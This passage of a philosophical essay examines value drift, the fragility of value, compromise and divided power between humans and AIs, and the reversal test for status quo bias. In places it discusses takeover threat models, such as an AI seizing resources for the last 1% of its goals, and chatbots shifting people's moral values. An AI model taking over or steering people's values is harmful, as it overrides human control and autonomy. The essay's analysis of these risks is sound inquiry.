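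This would make selfish rulers less dangerous, but almost everything would then go to their causes, where moral theories disagree most. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that people could be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wants may also never level off, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they succeed, but a million people who all want this will go on competing.

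Values that level off would help with AIs as well, and Carlsmith asks whether engineers could give an AI such values. An AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have less reason to risk a fight for the rest. A little kindness would then have a large effect, because the AI would give up almost nothing by respecting what others want. But if it could take over easily and safely, it might still do so for the last 1%.

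Engineers could also try to build AIs that do not optimise so hard. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which choose at random from, say, the best 10% of possible actions instead of seeking the single best one. This would reduce the chance of landing on a spike like the one in their proof. People rarely pursue one goal to its limit, which may be one reason their different values have not ruined the world. That protection could weaken if people used powerful AIs to get exactly what they wanted.

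### Divided power and compromise

People have always lived together without agreeing on everything. Carlsmith observes that our institutions are partly designed so that we never find out what our neighbours would do with absolute power. He therefore thinks that fear of AI, which seems to be purely about values, is partly about the balance of power.

Dividing power can protect people whose values differ. If Ana and Ben each controlled half the resources, she would spend hers on art and he would spend his on science. Ben, who values art at 0.49 and science at 0.51, would then get 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.50, or 98% of his best outcome. If value is instead the product of all the art and all the science, this division gives both of them their best outcome. But some ingredients of value have to be present in the same life. If people in half the galaxy had joy but no contact with reality, and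 people in the other half had contact with reality but no joy, someone who thinks a good life needs both might find each half worthless.

Cross notes in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a less technical account of the same research, that each good in the model could stand for one person's values. In that case, a ruler who cared slightly about everybody might still leave one person with nothing if satisfying that person meant disappointing too many others. A fair compromise would have to guarantee each person a share.

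Carlsmith also doubts that having many powers helps much if none of them wants what you want, and gives the example of an ecosystem of office supplies. He asks readers who find this kind of variety reassuring to explain why.

Compromise would therefore make living with AIs safer only if humans, or AIs that cared about humans, kept enough power to protect a share of the future. The same condition applies to human rivals, though it may be harder to meet with AIs that are too strong to need to bargain.

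Believing that value is fragile could make compromise harder. If we would find an AI's ideal future worthless, the AI may find ours worthless too, so each side will think everything is at stake. Human factions that came to see each other's ideal futures as worthless would have a similar reason to fight.

### Barnett on population growth

Barnett, who would let unaligned AIs have some control of the future, replied to Carlsmith with another argument that fragility proves too much. He agreed that if everyone with power were indifferent to him, he could expect to be treated badly. But he thought people who fear AI often assume something stronger, that every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. On that assumption, if humans don't share one another's values either, ordinary population growth must also be bad for us, since it adds such newcomers and reduces our share of power.

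Barnett doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, although his share of power would be ten times as large. He sees no reason to think differently just because the added population consists of AIs. He would not expect to lose from sharing the world with 72 billion human-level AIs, or with 8 billion AIs that were each nine times as powerful as a person. He makes exceptions for AIs that are warlike, stay outside our culture, or naturally unite against humans.

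Population growth makes a better reductio than a stranger running the universe, because it is familiar and plainly not a catastrophe. One reader replied that it is also much further from the extreme cases that the fragility argument is about. People who might disagree bitterly about how to arrange the galaxies still agree about most daily matters, and nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air. Most people also care about others to some extent. The reader would strongly oppose population growth if the newcomers were all sociopaths who would lie and steal whenever it benefited them.

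Barnett answered that the world runs mainly on self-interest. Adam Smith's baker sells us bread to earn a living, and even a completely selfish baker would have reason to obey the law and keep a good reputation. This is plausible as long as the baker needs customers and fears the police. A very powerful AI might need neither customers nor a good reputation, and then a lack of concern for us would matter much more.

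Another reader accepted that population growth helps us now but thought it might hurt us later. If the population grew tenfold and the economy fifteenfold, each person's share would fall to a tenth, but the average person would be 50% richer. But the number of galaxies within reach is fixed, so once they have been divided up, growth can't make up for a smaller share by increasing the total. Slower growth might eventually bring us the same technology and give us a larger share of the galaxies.

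Barnett replied that without rapid progress he would die, and his values would not shape the distant future anyway. This is a good reason for a mortal person to welcome growth, but the fragility argument is about what the long-run future will contain, and someone who cares about that may still object to a smaller share. Barnett's example refutes the claim that sharing the world with beings who have different values always makes us worse off, but it does not show that we would be content with whatever those beings eventually did with the galaxies.

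### Futures between the best and the worthless

The fragility argument makes every difference in values look like a catastrophe partly because it treats the future as all or nothing. Bostrom has suggested a similar picture, in which likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless. If that is right, people who want to do the most good should concentrate on preventing *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this picture of the future *Dichotomy* and argues against it.

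One argument for Dichotomy is that any fairly good society will eventually improve until it is close to ideal. The dictator who refuses to listen to moral arguments is a counterexample. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which many good futures might approach. But it is hard to believe that badness also has a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems far worse. Good futures could still differ greatly in how much suffering they contained.

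A third argument is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that only they count. The paper tests this by asking readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best experiences possible, with ten years of neutral experience otherwise. Readers who prefer the guarantee apparently do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments. The paper leaves the question open because people may be unable to imagine what other minds could feel.

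It offers two more general objections. Different groups may divide up the universe, and if those with the best values control 30% of it, the future could achieve about 30% of its potential. We should also be unsure which theory of value is true, and averaging over the candidates tends to give some futures a value between near-perfect and worthless, unless the all-or-nothing theories also put far more at stake than the others.

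These objections are compatible with the view that the very best futures are rare. *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example in which the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then achieves only about 3% of the maximum, but the results are spread out rather than split into two clusters. A narrow target also does not guarantee failure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

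Someone who gives up the all-or-nothing picture can judge different successors differently. They might expect a neighbour's ideal future to achieve 90% of what they hope for, the ideal future of people a thousand years from now to achieve 40%, and a paperclipper's to achieve none of it. They could then fear the paperclipper without fearing the neighbour. But they could no longer argue that an AI's future would be worthless just because its values were different. They would need evidence of how different those values were and whether anything essential was missing.

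## Whether accepting drift, or resisting it, is status quo bias

Anyone who fears a successor in proportion to how far its values are from ours is treating our values as the right standard. They may be, or they may just be the values we happen to have, in which case the fear may reflect status quo bias. People who are calm about drift could have the same bias if they accept drift only because it is what happens when nobody intervenes.

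In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they propose two tests for detecting it. They were mainly defending technologies that might make people more intelligent, but they thought the tests applied much more widely. They thank Hanson, among others, for comments.

### The evidence for the bias

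In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord cite, researchers rewarded students at random with either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then offered to let them swap. About half should have received the reward they liked less, so about half should have wanted to swap, but about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't an error.

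Fondness is a less likely explanation for what electricity customers in California told another group of researchers. Some had a much more reliable supply than others, and the researchers offered them six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the others had. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

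Part of the explanation may be that people give losses more weight than equal gains. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. The wording could easily affect judgments about value drift in the same way. "Our descendants will lose our values" sounds worse than "our descendants will find their own", though both may describe the same future.

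### The reversal test

Under the reversal test, people who think it would be bad to increase some quantity should consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side, and they should explain why. Most quantities could take many levels, and few of those can be better than the levels on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. For example, someone who doesn't want people to become either more or less intelligent should be able to say why today's level of intelligence is about right.

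Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that such a person might give:

- *Adaptation.* Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But circumstances change. A sweet tooth helped our ancestors survive and now makes people ill. Evolution also favours whatever spreads, which need not be good for anyone.
- *Transition costs.* The metric system may be better than the American one, and still not worth the trouble of switching. But a society pays these costs once, while the benefits can be permanent.
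- *Risk.* A change could turn out badly. This is a reason to stay put only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and people often find the losses easier to imagine.
- *Person-affecting ethics.* Perhaps we need only benefit people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. Then we have no reason to create different people with better lives. But few who say this would think it fine to select embryos with severe disorders.

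They don't think any of these justifies the present level of intelligence. Height is different because if everyone became four inches taller, clothes and buildings would no longer fit, and no obvious benefit would make up for it. A person can oppose making everyone taller or shorter without being biased.

### Testing today's values

The test can be applied to values, such as how much people should care about strangers compared with their own families. Someone who would be equally sorry to see their descendants care more about strangers or care less has to explain why people in the early twenty-first century got the balance right.

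Adaptation is a poor explanation, because values that help a culture spread can be cruel. The transition can do harm, since people build their lives around what they expect of each other, but that is mostly a reason to change slowly. Under person-affecting ethics, we would have no duty to give future people better values. We would also have much less reason to object to worse ones, as long as nobody alive now, or certain to be born, suffers from them. This view therefore fits the fear of being killed by AIs much better than the fear that the long-run future will hold little of value.

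The appeal to risk looks more promising. If value is fragile, a small change in values might ruin almost everything. But if every earlier generation's values contained errors, ours probably do too, and if small errors are ruinous, keeping our values would be no safer than changing them. Someone could answer that our values contain no errors *by our own standards*, but that is more or less true by definition, and any generation could say the same of its own values.

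Many people who fear AI don't need any of these explanations, because they don't want to keep today's values as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want later generations to make the changes that we would accept on reflection.

We can also ask whether we would choose today's values if we had been born with others. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) suggests a different test: a preference probably shows status quo bias if we would drop it on learning that the thing we prefer is not the status quo. An opponent of slavery passes Nebel's test if, like the early abolitionists, she would still oppose slavery when everyone around her kept slaves. But she would probably have approved of it if she had grown up in a slave-owning family in ancient Rome.

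We might not hold almost any given value if we had been raised differently, but the same is true of many beliefs that we have no intention of giving up. An ancient Roman would not have believed in bacteria. We can go on believing in them because a microscope would show them to a Roman as well as to us. It is much less clear that values can be checked in a similar way.

### Testing the speed of drift

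The test fits the speed of drift better, since speed is a single quantity that can go up or down. People who think it would be terrible either to lock values in or to let AI change them very quickly seem to be saying that the present speed is about right.

The current speed of value change would be an odd one to be attached to. If Hanson is right that values change roughly as fast as the economy grows, his doubling times imply that they now change about sixty times as fast as they did among farmers. A medieval farmer who thought the speed of change in his own time was ideal would have been horrified by ours.

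However, someone can oppose both extremes without thinking that the present speed is best. Let *r* be the speed of drift as a multiple of today's, and suppose that the value of living at that speed is

4*r* − *r*².

The first term stands for the benefit of correcting old mistakes, and the second for the harm done when values change faster than people can examine them. Freezing values (*r* = 0) scores 0. Today's speed scores 3, and twice today's speed scores 4, the maximum. The fiftyfold increase that Hanson forecasts scores −2,300. With these invented numbers, people who fear both lock-in and a fiftyfold increase are right about both, even though the present speed is too slow. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a peak. So the test mainly challenges people who object to both slightly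 faster and slightly slower drift.

AI may soon force people to make practical choices about how fast values should change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, short conversations with a chatbot moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the change was still there 14 days later. Two weeks is much shorter than a generation, and different chatbots might push people in different directions. But if most people talk to a few similar systems every day, their values could change quickly and become more alike.

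Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to how much control one generation has over the next. Some critics of genetic enhancement say it would give parents too much power over their children. Parents already have a lot of power, through upbringing and even through their choice of partner, so these critics should say whether they want parents to have less. The philosopher Michael Sandel apparently does, so he may pass the test.

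Hanson has to answer the same question, since he objects to tight control over the values of AIs but not to parents teaching their children values. He would leave control roughly where it is because he thinks much more would require a dangerous world government. This appeal to risk is reasonable if the danger is as great as he believes, but it gives him no reason to refuse an easy and safe way of influencing our descendants. His recent wish to save cherished parts of our culture suggests that he might welcome one.

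### A double reversal

Bostrom and Ord add a second test to deal with transition costs and risk. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely we should use it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than ever. Hardly anyone would put new poison in the water to prevent this. If so, we think it is better for people to have the extra intelligence, and we would have had a reason to use the therapy even without the poison.

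A similar story about values might begin with everybody relying on AI assistants that do not adapt as people change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such assistants could lock values in. Values are about to stop changing, so to keep them changing at the old speed, we start a custom in which young people spend several years living in a society very unlike their own. After the custom has become popular and no longer needs our help, people abandon the assistants.

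| Stage | Ordinary drift | Effect of the assistants | Effect of the custom | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Assistants arrive and we do nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| We start the custom | 1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Assistants disappear | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |

Suppose a custom had made values change twice as fast as they do today, and we had to decide whether to abolish it. Someone who would keep it apparently thinks values should change that fast, and so has a reason to start such a custom now. Someone who would abolish it prefers today's speed even when restoring it takes effort, so a dislike of interfering can't explain that preference.

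Unlike the question about poison, this one has no obvious answer. Nearly everyone would first want to know how the custom had been changing people's values. They would keep it if it had made people less cruel, but might not if it had merely scrambled their loyalties. This suggests that few people care much about the speed of drift for its own sake. They care whether it makes values better or worse, and it can do either at any speed.

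We can also reverse the story. Suppose persuasive chatbots threaten to double the speed of drift, so we set up a school curriculum that slows drift by the amount they add. If the chatbots then disappear, the curriculum stops values from changing at all. Anyone who thinks lock-in is dystopian would abolish the curriculum. Someone who would abolish both the curriculum and the custom in the first story is consistent, but still has to explain why the old speed is better.

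The custom raises a difficulty that the poison did not, because the people who decide whether to abolish it will have grown up with it and may love it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, considers the view that we have reason to preserve the valuable things we are attached to, and notes that people's attachment can gradually shift from an original to its replacement. If we ask our descendants whether they want the custom, they will answer with values that it helped to give them, while we would answer with our own.

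### Accepting drift because it is the default

People who are calm about drift should take the test too. Imagine a species whose members change their values only when they find good reasons to. An inventor offers them a machine that would slightly alter the values of each new generation, for no reason and in unpredictable directions. They would have no obvious reason to switch it on. If Hanson is right that reasoning explains little of the change in human values, we have always lived with something like this machine.

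Someone who would refuse to switch the machine on but sees no need to switch it off seems biased towards the default. They may have a good reason to leave it on if, as Hanson thinks, switching it off would mean giving up expansion to the stars, though that would not make the drift itself harmless. Nesov's opponent who compared human values to a changing collage might well switch the machine on. That person would not be showing status quo bias, but few people share their preference.

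A similar role reversal can test people who trust human drift but fear AI. Suppose AIs had raised every child for the last five thousand years, with results no worse than ours, and someone now proposed leaving the job to human parents. Many people in that world would probably think the plan reckless. Some of our trust in human drift may therefore come from familiarity, and to that extent Hanson's complaint about partiality towards our own kind is justified. But a long record of tolerable results is also evidence, and in our world human parents have such a record and AIs don't.

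### Whether existing things deserve loyalty

Conservatives answer the reversal test more directly, by saying that it can be right to prefer what already exists. The best-known defender of this idea, the Marxist G. A. Cohen, argued in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If you cheerfully destroy a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one, you have treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. In the biblical story of Job, a more painful example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten others, but the new children do not make up for the loss of the old ones.

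Nebel (2015) points out that this principle lets many preferences for the status quo pass the reversal test. If making people either more intelligent or less intelligent would damage an existing, valuable way of life, then it is no coincidence that both changes look bad.

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who defended handing decisions over to morally reflective AIs, thinks the principle is false. *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that we know people are irrationally attached to the status quo, and that the principle just turns this attachment into a theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to produce as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting an object's history as part of its value. A new statue lacks the old one's history, so perhaps it isn't better after all. This explanation works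 quite well for statues but less well for Job, because his new children's historical significance would hardly console him for losing the first ones.

The principle may not apply to values. A person who loves music wants music to exist, which is different from wanting people to love it, though the two are hard to separate in practice because music will not last long if nobody cares about it. Nebel applies Cohen's principle to practices and traditions as well as objects, and suggests that we may have some reason to accept our own values as given, though he warns that we can take this too far. In his later paper he prefers a narrower principle, that we should preserve a thing worth caring about when preserving it is good *for that thing*. It makes more sense to say that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship than to say that giving up a belief in family honour is bad for the belief.

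Samuel Scheffler bases the conservative attitude on attachment. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that our attachments to humanity and to the things we value give us strong reasons to want human generations to continue and to flourish. This sort of conservative need not want to stop cultural change. In an earlier essay, *Immigration and the significance of culture* (2009), Scheffler argues that trying to prevent a culture from changing is misguided, and that the legitimate way to preserve one is to extend its practices and ideals creatively. On that view, we could welcome descendants who made strange new music and still be appalled by successors who had no use for music.

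Hilary Greaves, who reviewed Scheffler's 2018 book, doubts that it answers the question in its title. She thinks it mostly reports that we do care about humanity and about things such as beautiful singing, and that someone who asks why we should care could just as well ask why we should love humanity. Her objection is especially serious in arguments about value drift, because the two sides disagree about whether our present attachments deserve to last.

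### What a conservative could have said in 1800

People in 1800 could have used Cohen's principle as well as we can. O'Hara argues in *What Conservatives Value* that conservatives cannot share a definite set of values, because each typically inherits values from a particular culture. A country gentleman in 1800 could have used the principle to defend deference to rank, strict Sabbath observance and duelling, since all three existed and he thought them valuable.

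A slave-owner could also have used the principle to defend slavery. Nebel would reply that it protects only things that really are valuable, and that injustice is not. He borrows Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids, and thinks that ending an injustice usually matters more than preserving what comes with it. This is a good reply to the slave-owner, but it relies on a judgement about justice that the principle doesn't supply. The slave-owner did not think slavery was unjust, and we could be similarly wrong about what deserves protection.

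Still, the gentleman may have had some reason to resist losing the Sabbath, since it was probably good for a whole town to rest on the same day. Most of us feel no need to bring it back, because we are attached to other things. If reasons to preserve things depend on attachment, he was right to resist the change and we are right not to undo it. Each generation would then have reason to hold on to what it has, but we couldn't use this principle to judge whether the world had got better or worse.

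The strength of the reason also matters. Harry (2007), in the Crooked Timber blog post *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking his readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have against other reasons. Suppose a society will replace a valued practice only with something at least 10% better. If it has the chance to make ten improvements of 5%, each building on the last, it will refuse the first and miss a total gain of about 63%. A weaker bias would avoid this, but it would also do little to resist drift.

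### Judging values by values

The reversal test assumes that we can compare how good things would be at different levels of a quantity. This is fairly safe for intelligence, because people who disagree about enhancement still agree that curing diseases is good. But when the quantity is itself a value, changing it also changes how people judge the result.

Suppose each generation has an ideal for how much of their concern people should give to strangers, and judges societies by how close they come to it. If our ideal is 30%, we will think that 20% and 40% are both worse. A generation whose ideal is 60% will think the same about 50% and 70%. The test is supposed to make us suspicious when someone's present position turns out to be better than those on either side, since few positions are. But here every generation will reach that conclusion about its own position, because each uses its own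 ideal as the standard.

Bostrom and Ord's own defence of enhancement has this problem. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as literature, music and humour, but these are benefits by our standards. A member of the tribe who learned about novels might have seen our interest in them as a defect. If we count only what both they and we would consider good, such as having enough food and not being eaten, the change looks like a clear success. This is probably the fairest way to compare two generations, but it leaves out everything they disagree about, which is where we most need help.

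Clarke (2016) argues on other grounds that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Value drift seems to be a case where the test can show that we need reasons, but not whether the reasons we give are good.

AI developers already face a small version of the problem. Many alignment methods collect people's judgements once and train a model on them, but people change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should then follow the earlier preference or the later one. The later one seems better if the person has learned something in the meantime, but not if they were merely tired the second time. We can usually tell these cases apart when the person can explain what happened, but a chatbot may have talked them into the new view without their knowing it.

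In *Destiny and Desire*, the philosopher Russell Blackford (2021) considers changes so radical that they would alter the standards by which people later judged them. He finds it plausible that we have no alternative to deciding by our present values, but points out that these include some openness to changing them. Someone who becomes a parent expects to care about new things and does not usually regard this as a threat. Our present values need not be the best even by our own standards, since many of us would like to be more generous or less vain. We can therefore apply a reversal test by those standards, asking of each value whether we would rather hold it more strongly or less.

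Blackford doesn't think this openness is enough for dramatic and unprecedented changes, and he sees some reason to make them in small steps. That would let people stop if they disliked what was happening. But they would judge each new step with values that earlier steps had already changed.
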